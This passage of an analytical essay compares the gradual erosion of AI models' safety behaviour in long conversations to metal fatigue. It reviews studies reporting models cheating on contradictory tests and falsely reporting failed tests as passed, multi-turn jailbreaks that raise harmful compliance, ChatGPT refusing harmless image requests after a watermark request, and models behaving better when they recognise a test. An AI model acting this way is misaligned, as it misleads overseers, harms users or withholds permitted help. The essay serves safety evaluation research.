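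The signal also appears to help cause the cheating. Artificially weakening it reduced Qwen's cheating rate on one task from 97% to 39%, and strengthening it on another task raised the rate from 41% to 87%. These changes to the signal were about ten times as large as its natural rise before a cheat, so the natural rise probably has a much smaller effect. Weakening the signal even more stopped the cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs the model then repeatedly reported that a failed test had passed.

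Other models followed the pattern less closely. In Gemma-4-31B, task badness rose before cheating on the contradictory tests, but it did not build up in a simulated business assignment, where most cheating came after one rejection or none. In GPT-OSS-20B, on another set of programming problems, task badness was high from early on, whether the model later cheated or failed honestly.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) measured how often five models cheated on 20 small programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the written specification. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%.

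| Pressure on the three models that cheated | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None added | 68% |
| Repeated failure and criticism | 86% |
| Threat of shutdown | 67% |

Most of the cheating therefore appeared without any added history of failure. Repeated failure raised the rate by 18 percentage points, but this comparison was exploratory. Ozer and Nti's planned test combined both kinds of pressure, and its result was no longer significant after they corrected for multiple tests. They also compared repeated failure only with its absence, so we can't tell from these data whether a fifth failure would raise the rate beyond the level after four.

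The contradiction in the task mattered more than the failures. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence telling the agents to follow the specification, leave the contradictory test failing and report the conflict, none of seven models cheated in 280 runs. Half of those runs included reports of repeated failure, which no longer led agents to cheat once they had an acceptable way to fail.

There is better evidence that one cheat leads to another. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), three models played ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row, with the solution hidden where they could find it. They often played several games before first cheating, then almost always cheated again. A late first cheat is weak evidence of wear, because a model cannot use a shortcut before finding it. The model could also reuse the shortcut simply because it was still in the context.

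An experiment in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces this difficulty by giving agents a new problem in the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the new one, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem had come with an empty record. One accepted cheat made later cheating more likely, as a crack makes further cracking more likely. But the experiment measures what happens after misconduct has begun, so it provides little evidence about whether honest failures lead to it.

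### More wear or more chances to fail?

Long tasks might produce more misconduct simply because they have more steps, each with the same independent risk. To find out whether the risk itself rises during a task, researchers need to measure the hazard at each step, which is the probability of misconduct at that step given that none has occurred before it.

Serval's experiment with numbered records shows why even a rising hazard may not indicate wear. Qwen3-8B processed 400 simple records and had to recognise any that it had seen before. The hazard for this part of the task rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards, but repeats that come 150 or 300 steps after the original can occur only late in the task, and they are harder to recognise. For records that repeated after 5 or 40 steps, the miss rate did not rise, with 7 of 120 missed in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second.

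Harder steps explain only part of the rise. The model also became more likely to mistake new records for old ones. It made one such error before step 200 and 39 after it, though the number of new records was similar in both periods. It made no mistakes in numbering the records over 8,000 steps. An agent can therefore get worse at one part of a task while still doing another perfectly, and a single score for the whole task would hide the difference.

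*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of unequal steps by comparing models at the same turn. The models had to keep a running total, and the researchers rewrote the earlier replies to contain a chosen share of errors. At turn 100, models without reasoning were less accurate when their history contained more errors. Even with an error-free history, they were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length and earlier errors both contributed. Earlier errors did not affect the reasoning models. The study measured arithmetic mistakes rather than misconduct, but the same method would work for cheating.

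Researchers could randomly assign each agent a number of real failures, then give every agent the same final problem with the same shortcut available for cheating. The shortcut should not exist earlier, because some agents would already have cheated and others would have had more time to find it. A comparison group would complete the same number of tasks successfully, with about the same amount of text. The table shows what each explanation predicts, using invented cheating rates on the final problem.

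| Explanation | No earlier attempts | 20 successes | 1 failure | 20 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every opportunity carries the same risk | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| A longer context raises the risk | 10% | 30% | 11% | 30% |
| A single failure is enough | 10% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Failures accumulate | 10% | 10% | 11% | 30% |

Another group of agents would receive only a message saying that 20 attempts had failed, as in Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues' test of the internal signal. If these agents cheated as often as those that had really failed 20 times, repeated failure would not have added to the cheating. The message would then correspond to a single heavy load, and the cheating to overload rather than fatigue.

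## Whether erosion levels off, and whether it can be undone

A fatigue crack keeps growing as long as the load keeps returning, and it stays in the metal when the load stops. A language model's behaviour, however, could change for a few turns and then settle, and a change in the context could bring the original behaviour back.

### A pull back towards the goal

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models keep moving further from their instructions. In one task, a model rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed rules: three bullet points, a formal academic tone and 100 to 200 words. The user kept making requests that conflicted with the rules, first asking for a slightly more conversational style and then becoming more insistent. In another task, models played customers of a shop or an airline and had to keep pursuing the customer's goal.

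At each turn, the researchers compared the tested model with GPT-4.1, which received the same conversation and the original goal. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

D = sum over all possible next tokens of q × ln(q / p)

Here q is the probability the tested model gives a token, and p is the probability GPT-4.1 gives it. D is zero when both models give every token the same probability. If only two tokens were possible, and the tested model gave them 90% and 10% while GPT-4.1 gave them 50% each, D would be about 0.37.

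Dongre and colleagues describe the change from one turn to the next with a recurrence, a formula that calculates each value from the one before:

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

The function g is the systematic tendency to change, η is random variation and δ is the effect of a reminder. For a fatigue crack, g would be positive and increase with D, because a longer crack grows faster. The researchers propose that in an AI model g becomes negative when D is high, which pulls the behaviour back. The equilibrium is the level of D at which this pull balances the drift.

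Suppose each turn closes half the distance between D and 20. Starting from zero, D would rise to 10, 15, 17.5 and so on, approaching 20 but never passing it. A reminder that took 2 points off D every turn would lower that limit to 16. A single reminder would lower D only temporarily.

To estimate the equilibrium, the researchers fitted a straight line to the changes between turns:

change in D = a + b × D

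The line predicts no change at the equilibrium D = −a/b, which was 20.4 for Llama 3.1 8B without reminders and 17.6 with them. In the customer task, reminders at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence of three models by 6% to 12%. Another model rated their replies 2.7 to 2.9 out of 5 without reminders and 3.3 to 3.4 with them.

The fitted lines are weak evidence of a restoring force. Suppose D varied randomly around 15, independently at each turn. On average, D would then fall by 5 after a turn at 20 and rise by 3 after a turn at 12. A line fitted to these changes would have a slope of −1 and explain half of the variation. For Llama 3.1 70B without reminders, the slope was −1.05 and the line explained 49%. A slow upward trend hidden in the noise would give almost the same line. In the customer task, divergence stayed in a fairly narrow band from early turns to late ones, which is better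 evidence against accumulation.

Reminders also reduced divergence less reliably than the researchers conclude. With reminders, the estimated equilibrium for Llama 3.1 70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7. For Llama 3.1 8B, the slope with reminders was −2.44, so a value one point above the estimated equilibrium of 17.6 would be followed by one 1.44 points below it, then one about 2.1 points above. Because these swings grow, the model would not settle at 17.6 under the researchers' formula.

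None of the conversations lasted more than about ten turns, and the tested models were small or are now old. Because GPT-4.1 read the same conversation, D would also stay flat if GPT-4.1 and the tested model drifted in the same direction. Dongre and colleagues studied only drift away from instructions, which they distinguish from drift in a model's values.

### Early change and continued decline

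Longer experiments suggest that much of the change comes early. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 models give yes-or-no verdicts on code, online comments and meals, either in a new conversation or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier verdicts. The earlier verdicts shifted the next one by about five percentage points on average, and 5 earlier verdicts had the same effect as 50. The direction of the shift is less clear. Temkit reports a pull towards the majority of the earlier answers, but the average score is negative, which under the published formula would mean a pull away from the majority.

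*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found another early shift in 57 real working sessions with AI agents, most of them on software. At several points in each session, the researchers copied the context and used the copy to ask the model a question such as "What's your favorite programming language?" They compared the answer with one given after equally long filler text. After real work, models were more likely to name a favourite instead of replying that they had no preferences. The shift appeared by the first tenth of a session and then declined slightly.

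This is a change of manner and has no direct bearing on refusals. One judge found an average shift of 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 3, but some of the other four found a shift in the opposite direction. Shuffled text from a real session, or text from an unrelated one, had about as much effect as the session itself. That is hard to reconcile with damage that accumulates slowly, because such damage should depend on the particular history.

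But some behaviour does keep declining. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) told four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about school. The student gave 14 replies in each of 1,200 conversations. After every two replies, four AI judges scored the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54.

Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 and was still falling at the end. The decline had slowed from about 8 points between the first two scores to about 2.4 between each later pair, and it would have to stop eventually because the scale ends at zero. The conversation itself may also have contributed to the decline, since a student who has already described the worst of the school day has fewer problems left to mention.

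Leins and colleagues point out that their result does not directly contradict the equilibrium in *Drift No More?*. A customer trying to book a flight keeps hearing about flights, which may remind the customer of the goal, whereas the student's friend never repeated the description of the student.

Behaviour can also stabilise in a new pattern. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that open-ended conversations between models converge on stable patterns, which differ from model to model. A model whose behaviour has stopped changing late in a conversation therefore hasn't necessarily returned to its original behaviour.

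### Why an equilibrium is not a fatigue limit

When a model's behaviour reaches an equilibrium under a continuing load, it has already moved from where it started, and the level at which it settles may be unacceptable. An equilibrium therefore differs from a fatigue limit, which is a load below which a part is as sound after ten million cycles as after ten.

Failures can also continue at equilibrium, because even a constant risk on each turn adds up over many turns, whereas stress below a true fatigue limit would cause no failures.

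A closer counterpart in engineering is shakedown. Under the first few heavy cycles, some structures stretch permanently in places and develop internal stresses that oppose the load. After that, they respond elastically. The overloads that strengthened the Comet's test section worked in a similar way. A structure that has shaken down can still crack later from fatigue.

### Refusals that persist

Some changes over a conversation make a model more cautious. DeVilling (2026), in *The Violation State*, ran 40 conversations by hand in the ChatGPT web interface, which used GPT-5.1 at the time. In 30 conversations, DeVilling uploaded a watermarked photograph of a room, asked ChatGPT to remove the watermark, and then asked for a similar picture without it. After ChatGPT refused, DeVilling requested four harmless images, such as a coffee cup on a table. ChatGPT refused 116 of these 120 requests. In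 the ten conversations without the photograph, it refused none of the 40 requests.

The refusals did not become less frequent during the longest conversation, which lasted about nine minutes, and temporary usage limits did not end them. Starting a new conversation was the only remedy DeVilling found. ChatGPT still wrote a short program on request in every conversation, so the effect was limited to images.

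The experiment does not show that an earlier refusal caused the later ones. The uploaded photograph could have caused them, since the comparison conversations did not include one. A filter elsewhere in the web product, rather than the language model, could also have blocked the images. Refusing to draw a coffee cup also does not make anyone safer.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports a larger experiment with mixed results. Jordan asked nine commercial models 60 questions, each seeking a critical opinion about a type of institution, which models often decline to give. An earlier refusal on an unrelated subject made five of the models less likely to answer, by at least 11.8 percentage points. It made Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to answer, by 16.8 and 10.7 points respectively.

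Refusal may not explain all of the extra caution. The models also became less willing to give the opinion after answering a harmless factual question, by 17.8 points on average. Jordan notes that the experiment lacked a harmless question on an unrelated subject, which would have separated the effect of a refusal from that of changing the subject.

*Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) reports a much larger difference. After five turns, attempts to obtain harmful replies had succeeded in 54.7% of all conversations, but in only 6.6% of those that began with a refusal. These figures are observational, and models are more likely to begin by refusing requests they would resist anyway, so the low rate could reflect the kind of request rather than an effect of the refusal. The best evidence that refusals themselves have an effect is still the experiment in which Li, Zhang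 and colleagues inserted them into conversations.

### Repair within a conversation

*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) argues that drift can slow down but never reverse unless someone clears the context, because a correction does not delete the text it corrects, and the old text can still influence later replies. A conversation would then be much like cracked metal, in which earlier damage remains.

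The argument is incomplete because text can lose its influence while staying in the context, as the bad examples did when Anil and colleagues added written warnings. In Ding and colleagues' sessions, inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens restored the usual manner in nearly every model. The exchange reminded the model that it was an AI assistant and showed it a brief answer. On separate tests of output format, an exchange without the identity reminder worked just as well, so any interruption of this form may be enough.

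Leins and colleagues compared several kinds of reminder. Some repeated the student's full description, and others only told the model to remember it. In another version, a separate model compared the student's recent behaviour with the early scores and wrote instructions to correct the differences.

| Reminder | Final score (0 to 54) | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | – |
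| Two sentences, on a fixed schedule | 10.9 | 22% |
| Full description, on a fixed schedule | 13.2 | 35% |
| Instructions written for the current lapse | 18.9 | 87% |

The specific instructions worked best, but they had an advantage in this test because their author used the same 18 symptoms that the judges scored. Sending reminders only after the behaviour had drifted worked no better overall than sending them on a fixed schedule.

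The researchers deleted each reminder, which repeated the description, after one reply, so they could measure how long its benefit lasted. The score rose by an average of 0.8 points over periods with a reminder and fell by an average of 5.2 over periods without one. The second figure includes the steep fall at the start, before any reminders, but the comparison suggests that a reminder briefly offsets the pressure without undoing the erosion.

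Ordinary turns may not undo the erosion. In one of Temkit's experiments, five one-sided verdicts had the same effect at the start of a 50-turn conversation as at the end, so the later turns did not seem to weaken their effect. But even an evenly balanced history shifted the verdicts, so some of the effect may come from having any history at all.

### The transcript at turn 100

A thought experiment shows where the change in a worn model is stored. Suppose a model has talked with a user for 100 turns and now agrees to things it would have refused at the start. Someone gives the complete transcript to a new copy of the same model, then gives the original model an empty context.

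The weights of the two copies are identical, so the context alone determines how each will behave:

| | Transcript of the 100 turns | Empty context |
|---|---|---|
| Model that held the conversation | Behaves like the worn model | Behaves like a new model |
| New copy | Behaves like the worn model | Behaves like a new model |

The two rows are the same because all of the change in the model is in the transcript. A worn aircraft and a new one would differ no matter what documents they carried, because the cracks are in the metal.

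The result holds only if the transcript is complete, including the developer's instructions, any tool results and any hidden reasoning that the model would normally receive again. The new copy must also be the same model version with the same settings. Even then, the two copies may write different words by chance. Commercial products can complicate this further, for example with a filter that keeps its own record of a conversation.

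Ding and colleagues ran a similar experiment, giving 23 models the context of one long session between a user and a Claude agent. Seventeen shifted by at least 0.3 points on the four-level scale, although most of them had taken no part in the session. It remains unknown whether a model shifts more after its own sessions than after another model's.

### What copying makes possible

Because the change is in a text, people can inspect, replay and remove it, none of which is possible with a worn metal part. Ding and colleagues, for example, questioned only copies of a session, so no question could affect a later measurement.

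Replaying a conversation can also locate the turn at which it went wrong. Suppose the failure rate on a final request jumps from low to high at some point in 100 turns. A tester can send the request after turn 50, then after turn 25 or 75, depending on the result, and keep halving the range. Seven tests are enough to find the turn, though each needs many replies to estimate the failure rate. If the rate rises gradually, the tests will show that instead.

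The simplest repair is a fresh start. Temkit recommends one for every item when a model judges a long list. But a fresh start also throws away useful information. When the coding agents in Ding and colleagues' study continued the same task, the relevant file names and error messages in the earlier context helped them fill in the details of their next action. In a conversation with a distressed user, a fresh start removes the warning signs, a problem OpenAI's safety summaries address.

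Restarting a conversation can increase the risk of failure if the model becomes less likely to fail as the conversation goes on. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of failing at the first turn and a 1% chance at every later turn. Over 20 turns without a restart, the chance of at least one failure is about 22%. It rises to 31% if the conversation restarts every five turns, and to 64% if every turn is a new conversation. If the chance of failure rose with each turn instead, restarting would lower the risk.

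### Memory that carries change forward

Starting a new conversation no longer guarantees an empty context, because ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can remember facts about a user between conversations. According to *PersistBench* (2026), they usually place a fixed set of notes in the context at the start of each conversation. Anything in those notes that pushes the model away from its intended behaviour will be there from the first turn.

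*Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three memory systems with conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief. Models with memory systems were more sycophantic than models given the old conversations in full, and the step that extracts notes from the conversations accounted for a substantial part of the increase. One possible reason is that a short note keeps the user's belief but leaves out the model's objections to it.

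Agents that save their own experience can change over much longer periods. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents that stored records only of harmless tasks still became more likely to carry out harmful instructions. This happened soon after they started using the records, and the rate then levelled off at a higher level. None returned to its original safety level. In longer runs, safety kept declining beyond 800 steps, so the apparent plateau may have been a slower decline.

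The change can also be sudden. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a simulated service agent whose safety stayed stable as its memory grew, then collapsed at round 60. The paper proposes that a specific incident in the agent's memory can trigger such a collapse. If so, the number of rounds would matter less than what happened in them.

Saved memory resembles fatigue damage because it persists after a conversation ends. But it is still text, and deleting it restores the original behaviour. In practice, the right entry is hard to find, since an agent may have stored hundreds of records that all look harmless.

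### Summaries and handovers

Compaction, in which an agent continues a long task from a summary of its context, does not appear to work as a partial fresh start. Across 169 compactions in Ding and colleagues' sessions, the shift in manner changed by only 0.03 points on average.

Compaction can leave a model's acquired habits in place while removing the rules that kept it safe. Chen found that summaries drop an organisation's policies, and newer models have the same problem. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested five compaction methods on long tasks with four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Compaction kept information that the agent could reread in its files, but dropped some rules that it could not reread. None of the alternatives consistently did better than having the model write its own summary, even when the agent could open a file with the full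 earlier context.

A summary can also add something false. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined 29 sets of instructions for writing summaries and found that most call for decisions and next steps. The model that writes the summary may invent a plan to comply. The agent then cannot distinguish the plan from an established fact, and the next summary may repeat it. The proposed remedy is to check each entry against the full history before discarding that history.

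The thought experiment happens in practice when one agent hands a task to another. The new agent receives the old one's transcript or a summary of it, and some models then inherit the drift, as in the investment simulations. Replacing the model without cleaning up the record may therefore do very little to undo the drift.

### Repeated fine-tuning

Further training changes the weights, so it can cause damage that remains when the context is empty. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on one professional field after another. Each round used 5,000 ordinary examples, such as medical exam questions. After each round, they scored the model's safety out of 100, based on its refusals of harmful requests, its truthfulness and its freedom from bias.

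| After training on | Safety score, ordinary fine-tuning | Points lost in the round | Safety score with SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further material | 91.4 | – | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 13.1 | 89.8 |
| Law | 61.5 | 16.8 | 87.1 |
| Code | 43.6 | 17.9 | 85.2 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 10.9 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | 7.8 | 81.6 |

This is the closest case to metal fatigue. The content of each round was harmless, but the losses added up and stayed in the model. Over the first three rounds, each loss was also larger than the last, just as a growing fatigue crack lengthens by more with each load cycle. The later slowdown is weak evidence that the process levels off, because Guo and colleagues attribute it to the score approaching its floor.

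The researchers also tried all six orders of medicine, law and code. The final scores ranged from 40.5 to 44.9, a spread not much wider than the usual variation between repeated runs. The order of the loads therefore made little difference, as Miner's rule assumes. However, the rounds used different material, so the growing losses could reflect heavier loads as well as a weaker model.

The proposed method, SafeAnchor, first identifies the directions of change in the weights that most affect safety. It then limits how far later training can move the weights in those directions, and tests the model after each round. The method slowed the loss to about two points per round but did not stop it. A second model, Mistral 7B Instruct, gave similar results over three rounds. Both models are small and several years old, so the rate of loss in current systems may be quite different.

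SafeAnchor adds a short period of safety training if a test shows that the refusal rate has fallen more than 5% below its starting level. The extra training was needed three times in 15 rounds and raised the rate by 2.7 percentage points on average, from 86.2% to 88.9%. Training for four times as long raised it only to 89.2%. These losses were mild, and the researchers did not try to repair a model whose score had fallen to 24.9, so the study does not show whether training can reverse damage this severe. A developer who has kept a copy of the original weights can always go back to them, but would lose everything the model learned in the later rounds.

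## Whether single-prompt ratings overstate robustness

The argument that single-prompt ratings overstate robustness has four premises:

1. Ratings come from single prompts.
2. In use, models face longer and repeated pressure.
3. Failures rise with exposure.
4. The rating does not capture the rise.

The first premise is true of the best-known public tests. Conley and Chang (2026) point out in *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report, that HarmBench, AILuminate and TrustLLM all stop after one reply, even though AILuminate has more than 43,000 prompts. The premise is becoming less true, because some developers also publish results from whole conversations. But they often combine conversations of every length into one score, which doesn't show whether a model failed at turn 2 or turn 20.

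A critic of the second premise can answer that most conversations are short. General chatbots give about five replies per conversation on average, so a test of first replies covers a good part of ordinary use. However, the long conversations are not a random sample, because people who want harmful help often keep trying after a refusal, and some people in distress talk to a chatbot for hundreds of turns. An average over all users would give these conversations very little weight.

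The third premise is true almost by definition if it means only that longer conversations are more likely to contain a failure. It is less clear whether the hazard also rises. Salmani and Lewis found that safe replies became rarer over 51 replies, while the hazard in Tang and colleagues' arguments fell after turn 10. The argument needs only the weaker reading, but that reading supports only the milder conclusion that a rating can be accurate for one reply and still be a poor guide to a hundred.

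The fourth premise is the most important. A single-prompt rating could predict the rise in failures without measuring it if long conversations multiplied every model's failures by the same factor, because a standard correction would then be enough. The premise holds only if models with similar ratings behave differently in long conversations. Researchers can check this by testing the same models with both single prompts and long conversations.

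### Two meanings of "overstate"

Suppose three models each fail on 1% of single prompts. The table shows how many of their conversations would contain a failure by turn 20, depending on what happens to the risk after the first turn.

| Risk after turn 1 | Conversations with a failure by turn 20 |
|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 18% |
| Rises by one percentage point each turn | 90% |
| Drops to 0.1% | 3% |

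For the first model, the rating is correct, and it overstates robustness only if someone reads it as a rating for the whole conversation. Arithmetic corrects that mistake. If p is the risk on each turn, then

chance of at least one failure in n turns = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The rating overstates the second model's robustness in a more serious sense, because it gives the wrong risk for every turn after the first. No calculation from the single-prompt figure can correct this, since all three models have the same figure. The formula would predict 18% for each, which is far too low for the second model and far too high for the third.

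Even when the formula applies, it magnifies any uncertainty in p. A model with no failures on 1,024 independent prompts could still have a failure rate of up to 0.29%, at a 95% confidence level. At that rate, about 25% of 100-turn conversations would contain a failure.

### Cisco's two comparisons

In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, an earlier Cisco report, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight models with publicly available weights. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. They also held conversations that averaged five to ten turns, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, played a hostile user and judged the replies. Single prompts succeeded 13.11% of the time on average, and conversations 64.21%.

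Cisco has a commercial interest in finding a large gap because it sells AI security products. It used one of them to run the tests and recommends such products in the report. It describes the increase as twofold to tenfold, but the ratios calculated from its published rates range from 1.7 to 8.5.

Chang and colleagues attribute the gap to the models failing to maintain their defences over a long dialogue. Yet a constant, independent risk on each turn could produce an average gap of this size. At 13.11% per turn, about 50% of conversations would contain a failure within five turns and 75% within ten, and the observed average lies between these figures. The results are more mixed when the same calculation is done for each model.

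| Model | Failures on single prompts | Expected from chance alone after 5 to 10 turns | Failures in conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 71–92% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 60–84% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 49–74% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 63–86% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 28–48% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 32–54% | 48.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.4% | 28–48% | 39.7% |
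| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 56–81% | 25.9% |

Three models fall within the range chance predicts. Four fail more often, though Mistral Large 2 only slightly exceeds the range. The simulated user adapted to each refusal, and a message written in response to a refusal may be harder to refuse than a prepared prompt, so the excess is not necessarily due to wear.

Gemma 3 1B failed far less often than expected by chance. Chang and colleagues suggest that Google's emphasis on alignment explains the model's small gap. Alternatively, such a small model may often have failed to produce what the user wanted. The single prompts and the aims of the conversations came from different collections, so the single-prompt rate may be a poor estimate of the risk at turn 1.

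The 2026 report covers 15 commercial models, with 2,006 single prompts per model and 6,986 multi-turn attempts in total. The last column of the table below shows how many independent turns, each with the single-prompt failure rate, would produce the multi-turn failure rate.

| Model | Failures on single prompts | Failures in multi-turn attempts | Equivalent number of independent turns |
|---|---|---|---|
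| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 10.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | 6.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% | 5.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% | 2.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | 0.2 |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | 0.4 |

About ten turns at a constant risk per turn would be enough to produce the ninefold increase that Conley and Chang emphasise for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3 Pro's fourfold increase would take fewer than seven turns. The ratio between the two rates is therefore a poor measure of wear.

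The results for Amazon's Nova models are harder to explain. All three in the report failed less often over several turns than on single prompts, which could not happen if every turn were as risky as a single prompt. Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest failure rate of the 15 models on single prompts and the lowest over several turns. GPT-5.4 had one of the lowest rates on single prompts and the sixth-highest over several turns.

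No standard deduction would put these models in the right order, which supports the fourth premise. But the order may have changed because the load changed. Conley and Chang deliberately included single prompts that had often succeeded before, so the Nova models may have faced more pressure from one prepared prompt than from a whole conversation. To isolate the effect of length, a tester would need to send the same message at turn 1 and at turn 20.

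Testing a setting only with single prompts can also miss most of its benefit. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered its failure rate by 10 percentage points on single prompts and by 45 points over several turns.

### Separate scores for Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports single-turn and multi-turn scores for several risks. The single-turn score is the share of replies that do not facilitate harm. For the multi-turn score, Claude Opus 4.6 plays a user from a description by Anthropic's policy experts. A conversation passes only if Opus 5 behaves appropriately throughout, so this score measures survival over a whole conversation rather than the share of safe replies.

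The scores for suicide and self-harm, without the standing instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app, differ widely:

| Model | Harmless replies to single prompts | Conversations appropriate throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.67% | 54% (± 14) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.34% | 58% (± 14) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.28% | 69% (± 9) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.28% | 61% (± 10) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.80% | 63% (± 10) |

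Mythos 5 has the best single-turn score and the worst multi-turn score. Its margin of error overlaps with those of the other models, so this reversal could be due to chance. But the drop from single-turn scores of about 99% to multi-turn scores between 54% and 69% is much too large to be due to chance.

The single-turn risk, repeated over many turns, does not easily explain the drop either. If Opus 5 had a constant 0.72% risk of failing on each turn, the share of flawless conversations would take about 51 turns to fall to 69%. On child safety, Opus 5 replied harmlessly to every prompt given on its own but passed only 86% of conversations.

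Part of the gap probably comes from the grading, because a reply can be harmless without being appropriate. A model that gives no dangerous information but never suggests outside help could score well on harmlessness and badly on appropriateness. Changes to the tests can also shift the multi-turn score substantially. *Section 8*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that the model passed 94% of self-harm conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 later gave Mythos Preview 70%, after what Anthropic describes as routine updates to its evaluations.

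The app's standing instructions raise the self-harm score from 69% to 90% for Opus 5 and from 63% to 90% for Sonnet 5. On single prompts they add about one percentage point, because both models already score close to 100%. Single-prompt ratings therefore don't show most of the failures or how much one of the most effective safeguards helps.

Some failures can't appear in a single prompt. In one set of tests, a user mentioned a source of distress, such as losing a job, and later asked for something that could relate to a method of suicide. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 recognised the risk about as often as Sonnet 4.6 but acted on it less consistently in later turns.

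The two scores also don't always change together from one model to the next. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to harmful single prompts somewhat more often than other recent models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations.

Single-prompt and multi-turn scores may both be too high if models behave better when they recognise a test. In audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A longer test could make the problem worse by giving the model more clues that it is being tested, so a multi-turn score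 is not necessarily closer to real use.

### When a rating understates robustness

A model that grows more cautious during a conversation can be safer than its first replies suggest. In Owiredu-Ashley's experiment, three of the four failures came on the first message, and no model failed after the second round. Anthropic describes a similar pattern in some child-safety tests of Opus 5. The model at first assumed that ambiguous requests were well-intentioned and gave more detail than it should have, but it refused once later messages made the bad intent clearer.

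In such cases, the arithmetic correction makes the rating less accurate. The four failures Owiredu-Ashley recorded came in 27 first and second messages, or about 15% of them. At that rate, only about three of the 15 conversations would have lasted ten rounds, but 11 did. A buyer who assumed that every model weakens with use might reject the one that is safest over a long conversation.

However, extra refusals count as robustness only if the model still helps with harmless requests. ChatGPT's refusal to draw a coffee cup, after an earlier request to remove a watermark, would look like an improvement in a test that contained only harmful requests. A fair test of later turns has to include both harmful and harmless requests.

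### A rating that includes length

The equivalent of an S-N curve for a language model would be a grid with pressure levels in the rows and numbers of turns in the columns. Each cell would give the share of conversations at that pressure level that had failed by that turn. The rating would also give the median turn of first failure, by which half of the conversations have failed.

Here is an invented example for two models:

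| Model and pressure | Failed at turn 1 | By turn 10 | By turn 50 | By turn 100 | Median turn of first failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, mild | 0.2% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 18.1% | Not reached |
| Model B, mild | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 2.0% | Not reached |
| Model A, strong | 1.9% | 17.5% | 61.7% | 85.3% | 37 |
| Model B, strong | 0.1% | 5.4% | 72.7% | 99.5% | 37 |

Under strong pressure, model A's risk of failure stays at 1.9% per turn, while model B's starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points every turn. Model B therefore looks 19 times as safe on the first reply, but both models have a median of 37 turns to failure, and by turn 100 model B has failed more often. Neither the first-reply risk nor the median alone shows this difference.

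Under mild pressure, fewer than half of the conversations fail within 100 turns, so the tester knows only that the median time to failure is more than 100 turns. Recording the median as 100 would make a very durable model look like one that usually fails at turn 100. Leaving out the conversations that did not fail would be worse, because the median would then describe only the failures.

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) propose a similar measure for repeated attempts to provoke harmful replies. They argue that a success rate after ten attempts doesn't distinguish a model that complies at once from one that refuses nine times first. They plot risk against the total computation spent on the attempts and record how much computation it takes to reach a 50% risk. If the risk doesn't reach 50% within ten attempts, they record the amount as infinite.

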